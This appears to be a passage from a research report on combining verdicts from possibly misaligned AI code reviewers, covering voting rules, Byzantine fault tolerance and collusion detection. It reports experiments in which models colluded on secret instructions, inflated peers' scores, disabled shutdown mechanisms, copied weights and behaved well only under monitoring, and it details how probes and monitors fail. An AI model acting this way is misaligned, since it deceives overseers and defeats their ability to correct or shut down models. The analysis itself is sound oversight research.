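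The colluders all voted to approve the flawed change in 316 of 504 attempts (63%). In a similar task, a committee chose between two options, and the colluders all voted for the one the evidence favoured less in 412 of 1,000 attempts (41%). When agents instead preferred that option and were free to say so, they all voted for it in only 1% of episodes. These figures measure how often the agents followed the instruction, not how often they persuaded the rest of the group. The agents were all copies of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, so the rates may not apply to the models a company would choose as reviewers.

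Mohsin and Rahman also gave some committee members the secret instruction but told them they could decide whether to go along. Of 2,362 agents, 560 refused, 674 both agreed in private and voted for the worse option, and the rest did only one of the two. The researchers supplied the plan, so this is still not unprompted collusion, but it suggests that many copies of this model will join a plot if someone proposes one.

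The agents' expectations of each other seem to have mattered little. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that nobody else had the instruction, in 43% of episodes every agent that had it voted for the worse option, about the same as the 41% in the main committee experiment. Much of this behaviour may therefore be agents separately obeying the same instruction, not collusion in the sense used here. Separating the reviewers would not prevent it, because an instruction that an attacker hid in the code under review would still reach all five.

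### Collusion on prices

Economists have studied collusion that needs no secret instruction. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models, mostly versions of DeepSeek-R1, act as competing sellers that set prices repeatedly. Their instructions were to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period and did not mention collusion. Each seller saw its own price, sales and profit. The baseline was the price sellers would charge if each made its best response to the other's current price.

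| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| One model with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient model and a simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
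| Five patient models | 3% |

The two patient models often explained their prices as a way to avoid a price war. A short-sighted partner weakened this arrangement because it couldn't credibly threaten to retaliate later, and a partner with less data couldn't easily tell when the other had undercut it. These results support two of Drexler's suggestions, that models should have different goals and different information.

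When Keppo and colleagues paired a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. The pair took longer to settle on a price than two models of equal size, but the price they reached was almost as high. An overseer who mixes large and small versions of the same model may therefore get little protection against collusion.

The number of sellers had a less regular effect. Groups of three models charged more than pairs, and prices fell towards the competitive level only with four or five models. Larger groups took longer to coordinate, so five models might have colluded in a longer experiment. The main findings also held for GPT-5-mini, a more capable model. Explicit instructions to avoid collusion affected the models' behaviour. Adding such an instruction takes almost no effort, so an overseer might as well include one,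 although a model that wants to deceive the overseer has no reason to obey it.

The pricing results are only indirect evidence about false reports. A seller that charges a high price is pursuing profit, as it was asked to, and can do so without saying anything untrue. It can also learn from hundreds of rounds and punish a rival that cuts its price. A code reviewer with no memory of earlier reviews can't learn or punish in this way, and it gets no reward for a false "clean". On the other hand, a reviewer doesn't have to learn which answer to coordinate on, as a seller does with prices, because "clean" is already the obvious choice. The results show that language models can settle on a joint strategy without sending messages, but they are little help in estimating how often reviewers would do so.

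### Models that protect other models

In the experiments closest to false reporting on a panel, one model assesses another. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They never instructed a model to protect the other model, which they call its peer, and told it only about the two models' past interactions.

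*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same researchers, describes the scenarios in detail. In one, the model works for a fictional company and scores 20 answers from its peer. Company policy is to shut down any agent that scores below a threshold, such as 80%, and the peer's answers are so poor that an honest score would lead to a shutdown. The model can also read a memory of earlier games in which the peer was cooperative, unreliable or uncooperative. In other scenarios, the model can edit the file that controls shutdowns, or has to clear a server that holds the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a model.

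All eight models protected their peers in some way, at rates of up to 99%. Their methods included inflating scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism and copying the weights to another server. Some models also followed the rules more closely when they believed people were monitoring them. The models protected even uncooperative peers, but less often than cooperative ones.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights in up to 97%. These figures measure sabotage, so an overseer shouldn't treat them as rates of false reporting. But Gemini 3 Pro also invented elaborate technical reasons to mark wrong answers as correct so that its peer would pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do tasks that would lead to a shutdown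 and called them unethical. Such a refusal is inconvenient for an overseer, but much safer than a false score.

Protecting a peer in this way is closer to separate deception. It is not collusion as defined here, because the peer does nothing and the model doesn't need to expect anything in return. Even without collusion, a panel can fail if its members are all lenient towards the model whose work they review.

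In the running example, a sound reviewer catches 80% of flaws. If each of the five learned that a bad review would get the model that wrote the code shut down, each might independently suppress half of its alarms. It would then report only 40% of flaws, and all five would pass a flawed change 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵). They would also raise fewer false alarms, so they would unanimously pass 88% of clean changes. With flaws in 10% of changes, the probability of a flaw after five "clean" reports would be about 1%, some 200 times as high as for five sound reviewers. (Half is an assumption, since nobody has measured this effect in code review.)

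### How far to trust the peer-preservation results

Kahn describes Google DeepMind research that casts doubt on earlier experiments in which models tried to prevent their own shutdown. Most of that behaviour came from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the model's goal, and it almost disappeared without such wording. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also ran the file scenario in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights.

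*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirmed that these models protect peers and usually do so more when the peer has been cooperative. The rates were within 10 percentage points of the original ones for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model or the service that provides it. The direction of the effect therefore seems more reliable than its size.

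The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. It found no significant difference in how much the four tested models protected people and AI peers. This counts against the idea that the models were showing loyalty to other AI systems. They may be reluctant to give an assessment that would harm someone they have worked with. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The main text gives 50 runs per group, though an appendix gives 100. With 50 runs, the margin of error for a difference between two groups can reach 20 percentage points.

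Nobody knows what causes the behaviour. Potter and colleagues consider four possible causes: role-playing, imitation of patterns in training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned from safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. The replication shows that the behaviour isn't always due to a misunderstanding of the task. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning included an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification for going ahead.

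More reasoning or more training won't necessarily remove the problem. With greater reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash protected its peers more, but Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 protected theirs less. In a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, the total rate of these behaviours was similar after each of three successive training stages (16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%). However, copying of weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8% while behaving better only under monitoring rose from 0.7% to 5.0%, so a developer who tested only for copied weights would have overestimated the improvement.

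It matters less to the overseer whether the reviewers favour AI systems in particular or any colleague, since the report is false in both cases. The models in these experiments knew what a bad assessment would lead to and had a history with the peer. An overseer can often give reviewers the code without saying which model wrote it or what will happen to that model.

### Detecting collusion inside the models

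If colluding models avoid saying anything suspicious, or hide messages in ordinary text, an overseer might instead look at what happens inside them. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model writes. NARCBench, a benchmark that Rose and colleagues published in 2026, uses a probe to score every agent in a group and combines the scores. Mohsin and Rahman report that in its main tests it distinguished colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1. (A value of 0.5 is chance.)

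Mohsin and Rahman argue that such scores are misleading for three reasons. NARCBench scores a discussion after the vote, when the outcome can reveal the collusion. All of its colluders and none of its honest agents are told to collude, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. Finally, researchers often compare probes with monitors that read only the public conversation, which may contain no evidence of collusion.

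To test the first two problems, Mohsin and Rahman scored discussions before the vote and added agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it. These agents' prompts included a note that they had refused, so for their own strongest probe, Mohsin and Rahman also removed the instruction and the private messages from the text that the model processed.

| Detector | AUROC without the control | AUROC with the control | Control |
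|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that looks for votes for the colluders' option | 0.99 | No detection | Score before the vote |
| Two AI judges that read the discussion | 0.97 | 0.67 | Score before the vote |
| Probe trained by NARCBench's method | Close to 1 on NARCBench | 0.46 | Compare colluders with refusers |
| Reconstruction of AcMAS, another published detector | 0.93 | 0.57 | Compare colluders with refusers |
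| Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe | 1.00 | 0.61 | Remove the instruction |

The reconstructed AcMAS detector flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of agents that refused and 76% of agents coordinating honestly. The strongest probe also relied heavily on detecting the instruction in other settings, though less completely. With the instruction removed, the probe's AUROC was 0.75 on the code-review task, and 0.77 and 0.80 for two larger models on the committee task.

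The third problem is that colluders often don't argue publicly for the option their group prefers. None did so before the vote in 57% of committee attempts and 52% of code-review attempts. Mohsin and Rahman built the best detector they could from the positions that agents took in public. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught only 5% of committee attempts and 36% of code-review attempts, compared with 86% and 87% for their strongest probe. Much of the probe's lead probably comes from detecting the secret instruction, which doesn't appear in the public record, and not from reading the discussion better.

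A probe that detects secret instructions can still be useful. If an attacker has slipped an instruction to some of the reviewers, the overseer would want to know, even if those reviewers refused to follow it. But the probe would also flag these honest models, and it may not help with models whose goals come from their training.

Mohsin and Rahman therefore trained another probe to detect the decision to collude. They compared agents that joined with agents that refused, using only agents that had received the same instruction and a free choice. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.73 with the instruction removed, so the models' internal activity seems to contain some information about the decision. The best version caught 45% of committee attempts with 1% false alarms. If 1% of panels were colluding, about 31% of the panels it flagged would be colluding, which is enough to justify an investigation.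 But a panel it didn't flag would still have a 0.56% chance of colluding, down from 1%, so the overseer could not treat that panel as cleared.

In the test most relevant to misaligned models, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned copies of the model on colluders' replies, so that the goal was in the weights rather than in an instruction. These copies voted for the worse option 96% of the time in a pilot, while the original model never did. The strongest probe distinguished them from copies trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold set on the earlier data, it flagged 21% of the groups with copies trained on honest replies and 28% of those with the original model, as well as every colluding group. The probe for decisions raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. The test covered ten scenarios and one round of fine-tuning, and the probes might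 have detected some trace of the colluders' replies other than collusion.

Probes also need access to a model's internal activity, which companies usually don't offer to outside customers. An overseer who mixes models from several developers to make collusion less likely may therefore be unable to use probes.

Reading the messages can work better than using a probe when models don't try to hide their collusion. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to records from a study by Shi and colleagues (2026), in which agents had colluded without being told to. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.89, because the agents had discussed their plans openly. An overseer who can see a conversation between models should therefore read it before relying on a probe. But the five code reviewers submit their reports separately, so there is no conversation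 to read.

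## Majority votes, averages and vetoes with untrustworthy members

An overseer who can see only the five reviewers' reports needs a rule for combining them that still works if some are false. The simplest rules are fixed and treat every model alike. For example, one rule blocks a change to the program when a majority of the reviewers report "flawed". These rules differ in how many misaligned models they tolerate and in how many changes without flaws they block.

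### How the fixed rules compare

Suppose each reviewer gives a safety score from 0 to 100 along with its verdict. A sound reviewer is never certain, so it gives 30 if it thinks it has found a flaw and 70 if not. The overseer can either count the verdicts or stop any change whose mean, median or lowest score is below 50. As before, sound reviewers catch 80% of flaws, raise false alarms on 5% of clean changes and err independently.

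A misaligned reviewer can do harm by hiding flaws or by blocking clean changes. A concealer gives every flawed change the verdict "clean" and a score of 100, and treats clean changes as a sound reviewer would. A blocker gives every clean change the verdict "flawed" and a score of 0. In the table, a rule withstands a given number of concealers if it still stops a flaw that all the sound reviewers report. It withstands a given number of blockers if it still passes a change that all the sound reviewers pass.

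| The overseer stops a change if | Withstands | Missed flaws, no concealer | One concealer | Two | Three | False alarms | False alarms with one blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five report "flawed" | 0 concealers, 4 blockers | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.00003% | 0.0006% |
| The mean score is below 50 | 1 concealer, 1 blocker | 5.8% | 59% | 100% | 100% | 0.12% | 19% |
| A majority reports "flawed", or the median score is below 50 | 2 concealers, 2 blockers | 5.8% | 18% | 49% | 100% | 0.12% | 1.4% |
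| At least two report "flawed" | 3 concealers, 1 blocker | 0.7% | 2.7% | 10% | 36% | 2.3% | 19% |
| Any one reports "flawed", or the lowest score is below 50 | 4 concealers, 0 blockers | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.8% | 4% | 23% | 100% |

If a rule stops a change after k alarms from n models, it withstands up to n − k concealers, which stay silent about bad changes, or k − 1 blockers, which raise false alarms. These limits always add up to n − 1, so an overseer who counts verdicts can guard against one more concealer only by guarding against one fewer blocker. A majority vote divides the protection evenly.

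The mean score does worse than a majority in both directions, because a misaligned reviewer can shift it by giving an extreme score. If three sound reviewers give 30 and two concealers give 100, the mean is 58 and the flaw gets through, while the median is still 30. If at least three of the five reviewers are sound, the median lies between the lowest and highest sound scores, however extreme the others are. The mean makes better use of small differences between honest scores, but that is a poor reason to choose it when some scores may be dishonest.

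Letting any one reviewer stop a change gives by far the best protection against concealment, but it raises many more false alarms. In 1,000 changes, 100 of them flawed, this veto catches about 6 more flaws than a majority vote when no reviewer is a concealer and raises 203 more false alarms, or 35 extra false alarms for each extra flaw caught. That ratio falls to 11 with one concealer on the panel and to 4 with two.

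A single misaligned model can also veto every change, including a fix for a flaw already in the program. Requiring evidence with every alarm limits the damage, but the model could still keep investigators so busy that they start accepting alarms without checking them. Reducing the influence of a reviewer that keeps raising false alarms requires a rule that weights models unequally.

The veto's advantage also depends on whether the models fail independently. If each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of being a concealer, a majority vote misses 14% of flaws and the veto misses 0.17%. If instead one common cause has a 10% chance of making all five reviewers concealers, the majority misses 15% and the veto misses 10%, because no rule in the table can stop a flaw that nobody reports.

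### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave computer engineers a standard way of thinking about components that may fail in arbitrary or malicious ways. It describes generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends the others, his lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors and may do anything. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

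If one of three generals is a traitor, the loyal ones cannot guarantee both that they will follow the same order and that they will obey a loyal commander. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant claims the commander told him "retreat". Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore split the army by ordering one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat.

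With a fourth general, the three lieutenants can tell each other what they heard and follow the majority. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they receive the same three messages and make the same decision. In general, withstanding m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals when a sender can put anything in a message. If the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, a solution exists for any number of traitors, because a lieutenant can prove what the commander told him.

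The overseer of the code reviewers has an easier problem, because the reviewers don't have to agree with each other. Each sends its report straight to the overseer, so no reviewer can tell different parties different things or misquote another. A majority of honest and accurate reviewers is enough, so withstanding m dishonest or inaccurate ones takes 2m + 1 models instead of 3m + 1. With five reports, the overseer can withstand two traitors, whereas five machines that had to agree among themselves could withstand only one. Lamport and colleagues note that the users of a system can do the voting outside it.

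The overseer must make sure every reviewer reads the same code. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty source can give different inputs to different processors. If a misaligned model wrote the change and controlled what each reviewer saw, it could win the vote by showing three of them a clean version, even if all three reviewed it honestly.

Accuracy matters as much as honesty. Majority voting among processors relies on all the working ones producing the same output from the same input, but any two sound code reviewers disagree on a flawed change 32% of the time. So a majority vote of five reviewers that nominally withstands two concealers still misses 49% of flaws when two are present, because it stops a flaw only if all three sound reviewers find it.

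### A proposal to apply this to AI

In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose running several AI models on each important decision and acting only on what enough of them agree on. They recommend 3f + 1 models to withstand f faulty ones, which means four models if one may be faulty. They would isolate the models from each other and vary their designs, training data and vendors.

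If a simple, trusted program collects and counts the outputs, an overseer needs only three models to tolerate a faulty one, because the other two can outvote it. A fourth model is worth having only when no such program exists, for instance in a swarm of robots that have to coordinate among themselves. A protocol for reaching agreement also guarantees only that the working models settle on the same output, which may be wrong.

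The choice of f, the number of misaligned models the system is designed to withstand, matters more. The theory requires that no more than f models are faulty, but lets those models coordinate as closely as they like. It is therefore not quite right that the theory assumes independent faults, as deVadoss and Artzt say, though they also say that a design flaw affecting more than f models at once voids the guarantee. Independence matters when an engineer has to argue that more than f faults are unlikely. If each model has a 10% chance of being misaligned and failures are independent, more than one of four models will be misaligned 5.2% of the time. With seven models, enough to withstand two misaligned ones, the chance of too many falls to 2.6%. If all the misalignment came from one common cause, the chance would be 10% regardless of the number of models.

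deVadoss and Artzt know that diversity is hard to achieve. They cite the Space Shuttle, whose four main computers ran the same software and which carried a fifth with independently written software as a backup. But Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made the same mistakes, so a fifth design reduces the problem without removing it. They also acknowledge that models with a shared flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. For an overseer worried about misalignment, that is the main case and not a side issue.

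The examples also show why it matters which action needs a quorum. In one, four of a car's five modules see a plastic bag on the road and the fifth sees a person, and the car drives on. This works out well because the object in the example is a bag. An overseer looking for hidden flaws should require the quorum for approval instead. If four of the five reviewers must report "clean" before a change goes in, two alarms stop it. With one concealer among the five, this cuts the share of flaws missed from 18% to 2.7%.

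Giving more weight to models that report more confidence looks dangerous. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes a rule based on confidence, and describes groups of seven language models that kept working with as many as six malicious members, on tasks with ten questions each. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested such a rule in groups with four strong models, two weaker ones and one hostile member that always claimed full confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, the strong models (all GPT-5) were right 85% of the time at first, but only 17% of the time after exchanging answers.

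Lee and colleagues fixed this by having each model score the answers it received and discard up to three that scored lower than its own. The strong models then stayed at about 82% accuracy, which is a large improvement but no better than they had done alone. The method also depends on models recognising wrong answers, and a reviewer that has missed a well-hidden flaw will not object to a report that misses it too.

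### Faulty and hostile members in groups of language models

In most experiments with bad members, the members build on each other's work, so the results show what can go wrong when nobody collects separate reports.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one member in each of six existing multi-agent systems produce subtle errors. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, where a higher-level agent compares the work of several others, by 10.5% in flat groups, where everyone talks to everyone, and by 23.7% in chains, where each member passes its work to the next. The ranking makes sense because a chain has no second version of the work to compare with. But the study tested only two systems of each structure, and the faulty member had different jobs. In the chains it wrote the code, while in one of the hierarchies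 it was one of two debaters working under a judge. Some of the difference may come from the job rather than the structure.

Of the four tasks that Huang and colleagues tried, code had the largest loss, at 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation. One wrong line can break a program, while a translation with one poor phrase is still mostly right. Adding an inspector that corrected messages, and telling members to challenge what they received, recovered up to 96.4% of the loss in the two most vulnerable systems. But the inspector was honest, and an overseer who doubts every model would have to doubt the inspector too. The experiments also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

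*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studied a layered group in which three models answer, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a seventh combines them. One deceptive member lowered the group's win rate against a reference model from 49.2% to 37.9%, which wiped out the benefit of using a group. In the worst case reported, on questions about a long text, one deceptive member in the second layer cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%.

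In that case each member had read only part of the text, and the model that gave the final answer had read none of it. The final model therefore could not check a false claim, and the other members might not have seen the relevant passage. Giving models different information was one of Drexler's ways to make collusion harder, but the result from Wolf and colleagues shows that a member with information nobody else has can lie about it safely. The overseer can avoid this by giving every reviewer all of the code and varying only what each one knows about the others.

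*ResMAS* (2026) found that groups became more resilient to random failures as the number of members and links between them grew. This finding should not be extended to hostile members, because a link that carries corrections can also carry lies.

Another problem with asking the models for a joint verdict is that they may not reach one, whereas an overseer who counts separate reports always gets a result. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of small Qwen3 models to settle on any number that one of them had started with. Only 41.6% of the groups succeeded, even though no model had a reason to prefer one number to another and none was hostile. Merely mentioning that hostile members might exist lowered the better model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Hostile members, when added, mostly prevented agreement and rarely produced a false one. This is little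 guide to what a concealer would do, since the hostile members were instructed to prevent agreement.

### Discussion before the vote

Discussion lets a reviewer that has found a flaw explain it to the others, but a persuasive reviewer can also talk them out of a correct verdict.

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an outside model can help or harm a group. Three models answered difficult mathematics problems, then revised their answers over several rounds after seeing each other's. With three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, 42% of the final answers were right. When an honest model from another family, gpt-oss-120b, replaced one copy, the honest members' accuracy rose to 71%. When the same outside model was instructed to argue for a wrong answer, the honest members' accuracy fell to 22%.

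Adding a model does more harm than good if the probability that it is hostile exceeds a break-even point, which Nilayam and colleagues calculate from the share of revisions that end in a wrong answer. That share was 89% in the original group, 35% with an honest newcomer and 90% with a hostile one, which puts the break-even point at about 98%. But as they note, the original group was already so close to the maximum that the share could hardly get worse. An honest newcomer raises final accuracy by 29 points and a hostile one lowers it by 20, so the break-even point for accuracy is about 59%. That is still quite reassuring, if the results carry over to other tasks.

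They also tested groups that already had a hostile member. On 31% of the questions that all the honest members had answered correctly at the start, at least one honest member ended up wrong. Replacing an honest Llama with an honest gpt-oss-120b reduced this to 6%. Part of the improvement may reflect gpt-oss-120b's ability, especially as the 6% counts its own answers. With GPT-4.1, the hostile member made little difference, and the rate fell from 9.1% to 5.4%.

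Models can change their answers for reasons other than good arguments. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that majority pressure suppresses members' independent corrections. In *SLMJury* (2026), which used small models as judges, incorrect judges swayed the correct one in 35–40% of the cases where one panel's judges initially disagreed.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion. In its model, members update their beliefs by counting the answers they see from others. If the members are alike, the expected belief in the right answer does not change from round to round, as *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) explains. Discussion then makes the members more similar without making them right more often. The 2026 paper also describes a rival theory by Hu and colleagues (2025), in which discussion can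 beat a majority vote under additional assumptions.

A hostile member upsets this balance because it never changes its answer. Suppose four honest reviewers each have an 80% chance of being right, and a fifth always gives the same wrong answer. In each round, every honest reviewer adopts the latest answer of a randomly chosen member, possibly its own. The chance that an honest reviewer is right falls to 64% after one round, 51% after two and 41% after three. Real models don't copy at random, but the example shows that a member can draw others to a wrong answer just by repeating it.

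### What discussion does to a lone alarm

When a panel is looking for hidden flaws, the dissent lost through discussion may matter more than any change in accuracy. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from different companies judge whether programs were correct, first separately and then in three rounds of discussion. On the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

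Before the discussion, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of these. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug gave up its verdict because most of the others disagreed, although it had found nothing wrong with its own argument.

Persuasion explains little of the rise in unanimity. About 80% of it still occurred when Shu asked the judges to look carefully again without showing them any other verdicts. Seeing other verdicts mainly affected the direction of the changes. When those verdicts were randomly generated, 89.5% of the changes were towards the random majority. The sample leaned towards easy programs, because one judge often gave unusable replies on disputed ones. The results still suggest that an overseer who wants to test an alarm raised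 by only one reviewer should ask the original question again in a fresh session, rather than tell the reviewer to reconsider. The overseer should also keep the first reports whatever happens later.

In the running example, discussion can turn a veto into a majority vote. If every reviewer adopts the majority's verdict, reviewers in the minority drop their alarms, and the veto misses 5.8% of flaws instead of 0.03%. With two concealers, it misses 49% instead of 0.8%. False alarms would fall from 23% to 0.12%, and an overseer who tracked only those would conclude that the discussion had improved the panel.

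Discussion does have an advantage when most members are honest but misinformed. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave false passages to some members of three-model groups and compared discussion with a majority vote over separate answers. With one misinformed member, discussion was never significantly better, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse. With two or three, it was usually better, by up to 24 points when the members voted at the end. An honest model can give up a false belief when it hears a good reason, but a concealer already knows the truth, so it has no false belief to correct. An overseer can get much of this benefit without the risk by applying the rule to the private reports before holding the discussion.

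Becker and colleagues also tested a one-sentence warning that the supplied information might be unreliable. It recovered up to 18 points under voting and caused no significant loss when the information was true.

### When the panel's score becomes a training target

A developer can use the panel's scores to train the model that writes the code, as well as to judge finished work. That model can then learn to produce flaws that the panel overlooks, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

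Suppose the writer produces 100 different flaws during training, and all five reviewers are sound. If their errors are independent, a majority vote has a 99.7% chance of passing at least one flaw, while a rule that lets any single alarm stop a change has only a 3.1% chance. But if all five reviewers share a blind spot that covers 5% of flaws, that rule's chance rises to 99.4%. The stricter rule is a good defence against a writer that exploits one reviewer's mistakes, but it does almost nothing about a shared mistake once the writer has enough attempts.

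Reward models learn from human preferences to score another model's answers. If training pushes too hard for a high score, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues combined several reward models and used a larger one to stand in for human judgement. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the scores disagreed, greatly reduced the problem. The problem almost disappeared when they used the combined score only to pick the best of many answers, without further training.

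Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that combining scores helps, but they were less optimistic than Coste and colleagues. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and the improvement was larger when the members had gone through separate initial training and not just separate fine-tuning. But models trained against the ensembles still found answers that scored well without being good, because all the reward models made similar errors.

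In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) later averaged the weights of several reward models to make a single one, so that a developer no longer had to run them all. They reported that the single model was more robust to inconsistent human labels. However, averaging doesn't remove an error that every member has, and the evidence that capable models make increasingly similar mistakes suggests that this is still a problem.

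These studies assumed that the reward models were trying to score accurately. A misaligned one could use its scores to steer the training. Under the lowest-score rule, it could mark down every program except those with a flaw it wants, and the writer would learn to produce that flaw as long as the other reviewers missed it. The rule protects against a reviewer that scores too generously, but it gives a harsh one a lot of influence. Under the mean, one reviewer in five can move any score by up to a fifth of the scale. If at least three of the five reviewers are sound, the median keeps the training signal within the range of their scores, although a misaligned reviewer can still push it towards one end.

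The overseer can also keep some reviewers out of training and use them only to check the trained writer. The writer will not have learned to exploit these reviewers' individual mistakes, so a large gap between their scores and the training panel's is a warning that it may be exploiting the panel's mistakes. If both sets of reviewers make the same mistakes, the gap may not appear.

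## Weighting models by how far they have earned trust

Weighting all models equally gives a careless reviewer as much influence as an excellent one. An overseer who knows how accurate each model has been can give more weight to the better ones, but a misaligned model can deliberately build a good record.

### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose several voters choose between two answers that are equally likely to be right. If the voters err independently and the overseer knows each one's accuracy p, the best rule gives each voter the weight

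log(p / (1 − p))

and picks the side with the larger total. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* credits this result to two groups of researchers, one of them Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*.

The rule is Bayesian updating in another form. A voter with accuracy p has odds of p/(1 − p) of being right, and each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by that voter's ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

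For example, one model might be right 90% of the time and two others 70% of the time each. The strong model's odds are 9 to 1, and its weight is the natural logarithm of 9, or 2.20. Each weak model has a weight of 0.85, for a total of 1.69, so the rule follows the strong model even when both weak ones disagree with it. The rule is therefore right 90% of the time, while a majority vote would be right 86.8% of the time. Two models with 75% accuracy would exactly balance the strong one, because their odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1. A model that is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

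If the models are similar enough in accuracy, weighting their reports gives the same result as a simple majority vote. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* shows when a majority vote is the best rule. With three voters who are each right more than half the time, majority voting is best whenever the weights of the two least accurate voters add up to at least the weight of the most accurate.

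Code reviewers can miss flaws or raise false alarms, so each needs one weight for its alarms and another for its "clean" reports. A sound reviewer with the error rates used so far has a weight of log(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, for an alarm and log(0.20/0.95), or −1.56, for a "clean" report. If there is a 50% chance that the model conceals every flaw, the weight of its alarm falls to 2.08, three quarters of its former value, while the weight of its "clean" report shrinks to −0.46, less than a third. An overseer who fears concealment should discount a suspect model's "clean" reports but still give weight to its alarms. If the fear is that the model will block good changes, the overseer should discount its alarms instead.

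Log-odds weights can also give one model a dangerous amount of power. Four reviewers that are each right 80% of the time have combined odds of 256 to 1 when they agree, so a fifth with an accuracy above 99.6% can overrule all four. Overseers often estimate accuracy by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to a model's record, so that a short perfect record doesn't count as certainty. Even then, a reviewer could overrule the other four after 256 correct verdicts in a row. A cap on the weights would prevent this, but it would make the combined verdict somewhat less accurate if the model really is that good.

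### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The overseer usually doesn't know how accurate the models are, because nobody has checked most of their answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with the same problem in medical records, where the true facts about a patient may not be available. Their method estimates the answers and the error rates together. Applied to the code reviewers, it works like this:

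1. Start with a guess about each change, such as the share of reviewers that called it "flawed".
2. Treat these guesses as the truth, and estimate how many changes have flaws and how often each reviewer gives each verdict on flawed and on clean changes.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each change has a flaw, by Bayesian updating.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

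A reviewer gains weight if it often agrees with the others and loses weight if its verdicts are unrelated to theirs. This can work where a majority vote fails. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most of the workers are spammers and majority voting does not converge on the right answers, but Dawid and Skene's method converges quickly. The paper also warns that the method is more sensitive to wrong assumptions than majority voting is.

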